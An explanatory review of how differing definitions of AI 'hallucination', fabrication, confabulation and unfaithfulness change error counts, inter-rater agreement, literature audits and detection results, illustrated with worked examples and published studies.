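# Competing names for AI failures and their effect on incident tracking and cross-study comparison

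## What the names mean and how a name becomes a number

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true. Sometimes the model gives a wrong date, summarizes a document and adds a detail that was not in it, or cites a book that does not exist. The most common name for such output is hallucination. People who study, regulate and report on AI also use the terms fabrication, factuality error, unfaithful output and confabulation. The terms overlap in meaning, and two people who use the same one often mean different things.

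The variety of names matters mostly because people count the failures. Incident databases collect reports of AI failures, benchmarks (standard tests) rank models by error rate, and medical reviewers average the error rates of many studies. Each of these numbers depends on a rule about what counts as an error, but readers often see only the name. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rule determines whether an answer is an error. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

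### The names and where they came from

**Hallucination** is the broadest term. In psychology it means a perception with no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces its first technical use to computer vision, where it was closer to praise because a program that "hallucinated" filled in the missing detail in a blurred picture. Machine translation researchers then used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. The survey treats "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the standard definition. When people began asking models questions without supplying a source, the word also came to cover false claims about the world. *Rigor in AI* (2025) objects that all of the AI senses differ from the everyday one, which presupposes a being that can perceive.

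**Unfaithfulness** means that the output contradicts the text the model received or goes beyond it. The idea comes from summarisation and translation, where there is always a source to compare with. A **factuality error** is a conflict with the facts of the world, whatever the source contains. An output can be unfaithful but factually correct. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, the correct year. Ji and colleagues point to earlier work that treated the source as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction between the two terms.

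**Fabrication**, an ordinary English word for inventing something that does not exist, became a category in surveys of the field. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with contradiction. For example, a model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone contradicts a known fact, while one that blames the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" has made up an animal. The survey's category also includes claims that nobody can verify. **Confabulation** is a clinical term. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) explains that it describes false accounts that patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. AI researchers have since given it several conflicting technical senses.

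Papers throughout the literature also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that compress a BBC news article into one sentence, and sorted the hallucinations by where the material came from. An **intrinsic** hallucination misuses something in the article. For a story about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London, one program wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office both appear in the article, but it does not describe him as a former mayor. An **extrinsic** hallucination adds something from outside the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for Goldsmith. Extrinsic material can be true. Another program correctly added that the election was in 2016, which the article did not mention.

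Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but tightened their definitions. Under their definitions, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. This can change how an error is classified. If the article doesn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, the error about him is intrinsic under the 2020 wording and extrinsic under the later one.

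### One clinic note under five rules

Take an invented example. A doctor writes in a clinic note that a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure takes lisinopril, 10 mg once a day, that her blood pressure today is 150/92, and that she should come back in four weeks. A model produces this summary:

> A 68-year-old woman takes lisinopril 20 mg once a day for high blood pressure. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough. Her blood pressure today was 150/92. She should return in four weeks, as Hartwell and Osei recommend in their 2021 trial.

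The dose is double the one in the note, and the trial does not exist. The remark about the cough is true, but it is not in the note.

| What counts as an error | Dry cough | 20 mg | Invented trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination as Maynez and colleagues define it: no support in the source | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Intrinsic error as Ji and colleagues define it: contradicts the source | no | yes | no | 1 |
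| Extrinsic error as Ji and colleagues define it: the source cannot settle it | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Factuality error: false about the world | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Fabrication: invents something that does not exist | no | no | yes | 1 |

The same summary therefore has one, two or three errors, depending on the rule. Rules that give the same total can also differ on which errors they include. The extrinsic and factuality rules both give two, but the only error they share is the invented trial.

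The factuality total is also correct only if the note is. If the doctor mistyped and the woman takes 20 mg, the model's dose is unfaithful to the note but true, and the factuality total falls to one. A person who has only the note cannot tell whether this happened. Confabulation has no row because its total would depend on whose definition of the word is used.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses yet another definition, which compares the output with the model's training data and the text it was given. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and at the end of 2024 a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong because its information is out of date, but under this definition it has not hallucinated. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where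 they took place according to that document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though the games were really held there, because it contradicts the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives a reason for separating factual errors from hallucinations, taken from Augenstein and colleagues, which is that testing factuality requires an authority outside the model, while testing for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

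### From the name to the number

Several decisions lie between a word such as "hallucination" and a figure such as "4 percent".

The *case definition* is the written rule for deciding whether something counts. Each row of the table is a case definition. Kim and colleagues use another, which includes only confident errors, so they would not count a summary that read "20 mg, but I am not sure". The *category* is the group to which a counted error is then assigned. Moving the invented trial from "extrinsic" to "fabrication" changes the total for each category but not the overall total.

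The *unit of count* is what an evaluator counts as one item, such as a claim or a whole summary. The summary above contains about eight claims: age, illness, drug, dose, side effect, blood pressure, return visit and trial. (The number is approximate because another reader might count "20 mg" and "once a day" as two claims.) Suppose the model summarised ten such notes and the other nine summaries had no errors. Under the broadest rule in the table, 3 of 80 claims are hallucinations, or 3.75 percent. Under the fabrication rule, 1 of 80 is, or 1.25 percent. If evaluators instead count each summary with at least one bad claim, every rule in the table gives 1 in 10, so a coarse unit can hide a threefold disagreement about definitions. Liu and colleagues define hallucination at the level of the whole output, which counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false, though they also want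 evaluators to make the list of claims explicit.

The *denominator* is the total a count is divided by, and different denominators give different but correct percentages. Suppose the model had received twelve notes and declined to summarise two. One faulty summary is then 10 percent of the summaries written and 8.3 percent of the notes submitted. If the ten summaries cite four papers between them, the invented trial is 25 percent of all references and still 1.25 percent of all claims.

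The *rater* is the person or program that applies the rule. Different raters can get different results from the same rule. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which five experienced obstetricians each classify the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Their counts of abnormal recordings range from 6 to 12, so the "rate of abnormality" ranges from 30 to 60 percent for the same recordings.

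The study by Maynez and colleagues illustrates each step with real data. For each of 500 BBC articles, they had five one-sentence summaries, four from programs and one from the BBC journalist who wrote the opening line. The unit was the summary, which counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked. Separately, annotators checked whether the programs' unfaithful summaries were nevertheless true. The percentages below are for the journalists and two of the programs: PtGen, which can copy words from the article, and BertS2S, which was first trained on a large body of other text.

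| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Unfaithful and not judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 65.3 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

The journalists hallucinate more than either program under the broad rule but do far better than both under the intrinsic rule. This is because a journalist's opening line often contains true information that the rest of the article does not repeat, and Maynez and colleagues presumed those lines to be accurate. The choice of rule also changes the gap between the programs. BertS2S leads PtGen by 2.2 points if any unsupported word counts as a hallucination, and by 7.4 points if true additions are allowed. Requiring only two of the three annotators to agree, rather than all three, would have left the hallucination figures the same or raised them.

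### Cohen's kappa

Because raters differ, careful studies have at least two people label the same items and then report how far they agree. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, since two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His first table, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts, showed two psychologists sorting patients into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. The formula is

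κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Here are two of the obstetricians from the hypothetical case:

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
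| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Obstetricians A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 of the 20 recordings, so pₒ is 0.85. A picks "abnormal" 30 percent of the time and C 45 percent, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 20 recordings, and Vanbelle and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.00.

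Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, as model errors often are. Suppose two raters check 20 claims. One flags a single claim, the other flags two different ones, and both pass the remaining 17. Agreement is again 85 percent, but chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, so kappa is −0.07. The raters agree on which claims to pass but not on any errors. For this reason, Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a separate measure of agreement on the positive cases alone, which would be zero here.

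A high kappa shows that two raters apply a rule in the same way, but not that another team uses the same rule. Two raters who follow Ji and colleagues could agree perfectly on the clinic summary, as could two who follow Bang and colleagues, and the two pairs would still report different totals.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, and they have names for its two forms. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of both. The **jingle** fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The **jangle** fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927 with "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example, is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. *Escaping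 the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives modern examples from personality research. As an example of jingle, "orderliness" covers both a questionnaire item about doing unexpected things and one about never being able to find anything. As an example of jangle, the item "I finish whatever I begin" is used to measure grit in one place and conscientiousness in another.

"Extrinsic" is a clear jingle in the AI literature, one word with several meanings. For Maynez and colleagues it means material from outside the source. For Ji and colleagues it means a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For Huang and colleagues it means a statement that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify, and for Bang and colleagues it means text inconsistent with the training data. The remark about the dry cough is extrinsic in the first two senses. It is not extrinsic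 for Huang and colleagues, because a reference book confirms it, and presumably not for Bang and colleagues, because medical texts in the training data would support it. Three researchers co-wrote both Ji and colleagues' 2022 survey and Bang and colleagues' *HalluLens*, so the word changed meaning within one research group in about three years. "Faithfulness" has also changed meaning. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as a failure to follow the user's instructions, which need not involve a false statement.

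The wrong dose illustrates jangle, in which the same mistake has different names. Ji and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination, and Huang and colleagues would call it a context inconsistency. Another taxonomy that Bang and colleagues discuss labels errors of this sort "input-conflicting".

Jingle puts unlike things into one count, so a total for "hallucinations" may include both harmless true remarks and wrong doses. Jangle makes a count too low when a search for "hallucination" misses what someone else filed as "unfaithful output", and too high when one event enters a database twice under two names.

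In a comparison, jingle makes a difference between rules look like a difference between models. Two teams could score the same ten clinic summaries, one with the broad rule and one with the fabrication rule, and publish "hallucination rates" of 3.75 and 1.25 percent. A reader would conclude that the second team's model was three times as reliable, although both teams scored the same text from the same model. Jangle keeps apart two results that would be useful to compare.

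Jingle harms a *pooled average* more than jangle does. The mean of 3.75 and 1.25 percent is 2.5 percent, a rate that neither rule yields. Jangle leaves some studies out of the average, and if each discipline prefers its own word, the missing studies will not be a random selection. Hanfstingl and colleagues conclude that systematic reviews and meta-analyses, as currently done, detect neither fault.

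Psychologists have worked harder on jangle than on jingle. According to *Beyond redundancy*, this is because jangle is relatively easy to find, since standard statistical tools can show that two scales measure the same thing. Jingle is probably worse for error rates, though. A wider search can find the results that jangle hides, but when one name covers different things, people can combine their rates without any warning that they don't match. Merging names is not always safe, either. Wulff and Mata caution that concepts with similar descriptions can be distinct in theory, as the feeling of stress is distinct from the level of cortisol in the blood.

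### Where a yes-or-no label is too coarse

So far each claim has either been an error or not. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, a blog post from September 2025, Reiter argues that this is too simple for real use, partly because errors differ in severity. A consultation summary that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while one that wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. A system that makes more errors may therefore be better if fewer of them are dangerous. In the clinic summary, the doubled dose matters far more than the cough, yet the broad rule gives each one point.

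Reiter also describes true statements that mislead. A basketball report reads "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something false, even if it is literally true. This is another case definition, and it could change the verdict on the clinic summary, because a hurried doctor who reads "Lisinopril can cause a dry cough" might well assume that this patient has one.

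Competent readers can differ on what counts as an error. Readers disagreed about whether a sentence about a basketball team's "frontcourt" was false, because some take the word to cover two players and others three. They may also differ on whether an attraction 10 km away is "close". A consultation summary that reports both no family history of bowel issues and a father with colon cancer must contain an error, but nobody can tell which statement is wrong. Reiter notes that even the number of errors in a text can depend on how one analyses it.

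Grading errors by severity would address part of this problem, and Reiter points to schemes for doing this, including one from machine translation with the levels major, minor and neutral. But each extra level gives raters another judgment to disagree on, and two studies with different severity scales are no easier to compare than two with different definitions.

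## Audits of how researchers define false outputs

To measure how much these definitions vary, four groups have read large numbers of papers and recorded how each one uses the term. Two also sent questionnaires to researchers. All four found that usage varies and that many papers omit details readers need, but the groups' figures need to be interpreted carefully.

### How many papers define the term

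Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, ran the widest search. They queried fourteen databases, from PubMed to Google Scholar, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they retrieved, 333 contained a definition of AI hallucination, either original or taken from an earlier paper. Their list is chronological and reaches 2023 by its 52nd entry, so most of the definitions appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

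The audit found no consistent definition of "hallucination", even within a single task. In machine translation, one team described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated. A translation that stays on topic but drops half the sentence would fit only the second description. The proposed replacements for "hallucination" were not always defined either. The audit listed two papers under "confabulation" and three under "fabrication", and one paper in each group gave no definition.

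The study is better read as a catalogue of definitions than as a measurement. The 333 records do not give the share of AI papers that define the term, because the databases overlap and many of the other records concerned psychiatric symptoms or image processing. Maleki and colleagues sorted the 333 definitions by field and had ChatGPT 3.5 summarise each group, but they did not count how many definitions differ in substance. Most of the summaries are general enough to fit any field.

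In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 papers that dealt with hallucination in substance. They found the papers by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive for natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language), for work released up to April 2024. Only 44 of the papers defined hallucination, but 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 measured something they had not defined. Papers that relied on statistical scores alone used 25 different ones.

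Eight of the 103 papers concern data augmentation, in which researchers deliberately invent extra training examples, so "hallucination" may not mean an error in those papers. Excluding them changes the result little, since at least 51 of the other 95 papers do not define the term.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report 31 "frameworks" for hallucination. They listed eight attributes that definitions mention, such as confidence, fluency and unfaithfulness, and counted each combination as a separate framework. This probably overstates the disagreement. For example, "unfaithful to the source" and "fluent but unfaithful to the source" count as two frameworks, but raters who used them would mark nearly the same sentences, because current models almost always write fluently.

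The same team surveyed 171 researchers and practitioners, whom they reached by email, through social media and at 15 randomly chosen American universities. The respondents defined hallucination in their own words, producing 12 frameworks. When asked for a better word, about 54 percent kept "hallucination" or had no alternative. Of the rest, 40.46 percent proposed "fabrication", which is about 18 percent of the whole sample, or some 30 people. Kim and colleagues later cited the 40.46 percent as if it were the share of all respondents. The question listed "fabrications" as its first example of an alternative, which may have prompted some of the answers.

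### What raters compared the output with

In a human evaluation, people read a model's output and mark the errors. Researchers generally regard this as the most reliable method and use the results to build and test automatic detectors. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) screened 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 at the main NLP conferences and in two journals, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and some form of human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms occurred, read the top 150, and kept 61, which reported 64 evaluations. Nearly half of the evaluations (31) were of summaries.

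In most of the 64, raters compared the output with the source text, and in seven they compared it with outside knowledge. In eleven, Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell what the raters had compared it with.

Five evaluations did not define hallucination, and some of the definitions in the others would be hard to apply. Under one set of instructions, output scored 0 only if it had "no stuff that is not factual", and scored 1 if it contained any error or was gibberish. Another, written for hospital discharge, covered missing as well as incorrect information, so a summary of the clinic note that left out lisinopril would contain a hallucination. None of the five rules applied to the note earlier would count that omission.

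Schmidtová and colleagues then looked for ten details in each evaluation:

- the definition
- the type of annotation, such as yes-or-no labels or a rating scale
- the written guidelines
- the number of raters
- who the raters were
- what skills they needed
- what they earned
- the interface they worked in
- the quality checks
- the measure of inter-rater agreement

Eight of the 64 evaluations supplied all ten, and 14 supplied fewer than half.

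Twenty-seven papers did not report agreement between raters. Eight of these had a single rater or did not state how many there were, so the other 19 could presumably have reported a figure. Among the 37 that did, Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that researchers leave out low figures, partly because reviewers may hold them against a paper. If so, the published record makes these definitions look easier to apply consistently than they are.

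Several of the conferences use a responsible research checklist to ask authors for the full instructions they gave to raters. Of the 47 papers published where the checklist was in force, 14 still left out the instructions.

### Whether a hedged error counts

Kim and colleagues looked at how other researchers treat wrong answers that express uncertainty, such as "I think it was 1998, but I am not sure". Their own taxonomy excludes such answers from hallucination. They took all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and sorted them by how they define the term.

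| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to the source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The 35 percent may overestimate the share of papers that would exclude the hedged answer, because that row combines "confident" with "plausible," and a wrong answer can sound plausible while expressing doubt. The second row may overestimate the share that would include it, since it probably counts papers that don't address confidence at all.

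Kim and colleagues seem to have misclassified at least one paper. They list *HalluLens*, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, under "any factual error", although its definition excludes some factual errors, such as answers that are merely out of date. Kim and colleagues do not report who sorted the papers or how often the sorters agreed, so it is hard to know how common such misclassifications are.

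Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them about the taxonomy. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues give no response rate. In the survey, "uncertainty" covered both doubt expressed in a model's answer and doubt that researchers estimate from the model's internal probabilities. A respondent could therefore want hallucination kept separate from the estimated kind and still count a hedged wrong answer as a hallucination.

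### Why the audits disagree

Three of the audits give an answer, or imply one, to the same simple question of how often researchers leave hallucination undefined.

| Audit | What the auditors read | No definition |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 103 papers on hallucination | 57% |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | 64 human evaluations of hallucination | 8% |
| Kim and colleagues | 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title | 0% |

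Part of the difference comes from the samples. Researchers who hire people to mark hallucinations have to give them some idea of what to look for, so a sample of human evaluations will contain more definitions than a general sample. The rest probably comes from what the auditors accepted as a definition. Schmidtová and colleagues recorded "even the most vague statements". Kim and colleagues had no category for papers without a definition, so the people sorting the papers must have inferred one wherever it was missing.

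The audits showed the same inconsistency they were studying, because they used different criteria for what counts as a definition. None of them published a figure for agreement between readers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had at least three people check the coding. Schmidtová and colleagues assigned each paper to one reader, had two people go over the results, and state that they did not test agreement. It would be a mistake to quote either 57 percent or 8 percent as the rate for the whole field.

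Search terms also limit all four audits. Each team searched for "hallucination", and two also searched for "confabulation" or "fabrication". Most of these samples would miss a paper that reports only "factuality errors" or "unfaithful output", so the audits are better evidence of how the meaning of "hallucination" varies than of how many names researchers use for the same error.

### What reading papers cannot show

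Four teams with different samples found that definitions vary and that some papers omit them, which is good evidence for both findings. The audits cannot show that another definition would have changed any published result, because the auditors read descriptions of studies and did not relabel any output.

Differently worded definitions can still produce the same count. If the only fault in the clinic summary were the doubled dose, a team that counts unsupported statements and a team that counts false ones would both report one error. How often the choice of definition changes the count therefore depends on what kinds of errors the models make, which none of the audits examined. Raters may also have worked from a careful handbook that was never published, so a missing definition does not prove that they had no rule.

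Later authors do not always keep this distinction. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, write that the variety of concepts makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. This is plausible, but they state it as a premise in their introduction and do not test it in their review of 21 sources.

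### Definitions that follow the task

Some of the variation may be sensible. A summary should be checked against its source and a quiz answer against the facts, so a single definition would serve one of them badly. *Large Language Models Can Extract Metadata for Annotation of Human Neuroimaging Publications* used models to label brain-imaging papers with terms from a fixed list. It counted a hallucination only when a model produced something that did not exist, such as an invented diagnosis written in the style of the list. It recorded a real label attached to the wrong paper as a false positive. The distinction is useful for this task because inventing a term and misapplying a real one are different faults.

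Liu and colleagues develop this argument furthest. They argue that all definitions of hallucination share the same structure and differ only in what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

The audits partly support the view that definitions differ because tasks differ. Schmidtová and colleagues found that evaluators of summaries, translations and text generated from data normally compare the output with the input, as one would expect. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that definitions cluster by task, so a large number of definitions doesn't prove that the field is confused.

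The task determines what to compare the output with, but researchers must still decide how to classify a statement that the comparison neither confirms nor refutes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a retrieved document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. The model names a capital anyway and adds that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown, and they count only false claims as hallucinations. A rule like that of Maynez and colleagues, which counts anything the source does not support, would also include the population, giving two hallucinations instead of one for the same output.

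This happens in real papers too. Two of the definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected come from work on summarisation, published a year apart. One covers content "not directly inferable from the source text", and the other covers content that is factually inconsistent with the source. Read literally, only the first includes the dry cough. The task does not obviously determine the choice about confidence either. In Kim and colleagues' sample, the 68 papers concerned with factual error split almost evenly between the first two rows. Schmidtová and colleagues found that what raters compared the output with varied more in question answering than in any other task.

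Even when a definition suits its task, readers can't tell what the resulting rate measures unless the researchers state what they compared the output with. In 11 of the 64 human evaluations, the researchers did not make this clear.

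## Experiments that apply different labels to the same outputs

To find out whether a different definition would have changed a result, researchers have to keep the outputs, or at least the questions, fixed and change only the label or the measure. Several teams published such experiments in 2025 and 2026. One concerns "confabulation", which researchers use in nearly opposite senses.

### Two meanings of confabulation

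Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed a program uses when it picks its words. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, which is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein. The model confabulates if it sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D when given identical instructions. Their definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them.

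Kim and colleagues use the word for answers that stay wrong however the question is rephrased. If some rephrasing produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

| Answers to the Sotorasib question over many attempts | 2024 definition | 2026 definition |
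|---|---|---|
| G12D at first, G12C on some later attempts | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| G12D every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong target every time | Confabulation | Confabulation |

If all of a model's errors were of the kind in the second row, the share classed as confabulations would be zero under one definition and 100 percent under the other.

Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the two definitions do not come from rival schools. Both papers connect confabulation with missing knowledge, but they differ over how a model behaves when it lacks a fact. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to guess, so that its answers vary, while Kim and colleagues expect it to fail however the question is asked, and either behavior is possible.

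*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, still uses the 2024 sense of "confabulation", applying it to answers that are arbitrary or incompatible across repeated attempts. It also gives "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in short question answering. This adds a further mismatch, because G12D is a real mutation and a model that gives it as the answer has not invented anything.

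Farquhar and colleagues built a detector on their definition. It samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the *semantic entropy*,

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. A simpler version estimates P(c) by counting. If six of the ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30, and ten with the same meaning score zero. A model that answers G12D ten times therefore gets the same score as one that is right ten times, and the detector misses exactly the errors in the second row of the table.

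The program can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these compatible answers in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

The evaluation labeled answers as right or wrong rather than by the 2024 definition of confabulation. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which are not confabulations in the 2024 sense, so Farquhar and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

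### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues turned their definition into a labelling procedure. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with no documents to consult. If a model answered the original question correctly, the question needed no error label. If it answered wrongly, they asked again under 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases that added no hints, three instructions that requested only an answer, and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words.

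Write correct(c) = 1 if the response under condition c is right, and unc(c) = 1 if it expresses uncertainty. The conditions include the original prompt. Each wrongly answered question then gets one label:

| Label | Rule | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | correct(c) = 1 for at least one c | yes |
| Expressed uncertainty | correct(c) = 0 for every c, and unc(c) = 1 for at least one c | no |
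| Confabulation | correct(c) = 0 and unc(c) = 0 for every c | yes |

An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one paraphrase of the question correctly. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17 percent of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13 percent. Kim and colleagues take a single success as a sign that the model has access to the fact, but some successes may be luck. A model that guesses right one time in fifty has an 18 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 45 percent chance in thirty. Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so these figures probably overstate the problem.

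The labels also depend on which paraphrases the researchers try. Adding more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels, which agreed with labels from the full pool of 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. This test is fairly generous because the ten came from the same 30. Changing the randomness settings mattered less. Llama repeated its exact wording only 34 percent of the time, but the labels agreed 85 percent of the time.

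### The effect of permission to say "I don't know"

The same team then kept all the earlier conditions and added a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The figures below use ten paraphrases and are shares of the wrongly answered questions.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
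| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The share of errors that counted as hallucinations (the first two rows) therefore fell from 98 to 68 percent, even though the models' answers to the original questions had not changed.

Part of this shift follows from the labelling rule. If a model declined to answer once, the question moved from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, even if the model gave a confident wrong answer under every other condition. A user who asked that question once, without the extra instruction, would still have received the confident wrong answer, so 0.32 is not the share of errors in which a user would see any doubt. It does show that a confabulation rate means little unless the researchers state whether they ever allowed the model to abstain.

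Kim and colleagues report these shares for the two models combined, so the experiment does not show whether changing the label would affect how models rank.

### Detection and correction by label

The next step was to run 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and score them separately for each label. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels. Seven of them look for signs that the model is uncertain. The table gives their average results, in percent. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors that the methods turned into right answers.

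| Label | Missed, answer-only | Missed, "I don't know" allowed | Corrected, answer-only | Corrected, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2 | 50.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The difference in correction is large and appears under both labelling schemes. Methods that bring in outside information did better on confabulations, correcting about 20 percent of them. The differences in detection are less certain because the seven methods varied widely, with a standard deviation in miss rate of between 21 and 34 percentage points.

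One objection is that the correction result is circular, since confabulations are defined as the errors that rewording does not fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording, which answers part of the objection. But questions that a model gets wrong under every tested condition are presumably hard for that model, and most methods would do worse on hard questions, so difficulty could also explain the gap. The result supports reporting the labels separately, but it is weaker evidence that they correspond to two different mechanisms inside the model.

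The label also determines whether a detector appears to work. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty (0.61 under the answer-only scheme, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions). Researchers who count every wrong answer as a hallucination would call this a success, but Kim and colleagues call it a failure because they don't count answers that admit doubt as hallucinations.

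All these figures come from two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, answering trivia-style questions from memory. A larger model might know more of the answers or decline more often, which would change the shares. The experiment also does not cover unfaithfulness, because the models had no source text to contradict.

### Answers that change with the prompt

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) relabelled errors by a similar principle on multiple-choice tests, where changed answers are easy to spot. They ran 16 models from six families on eight benchmarks and varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, they shuffled the example questions at the start of the prompt 50 times.

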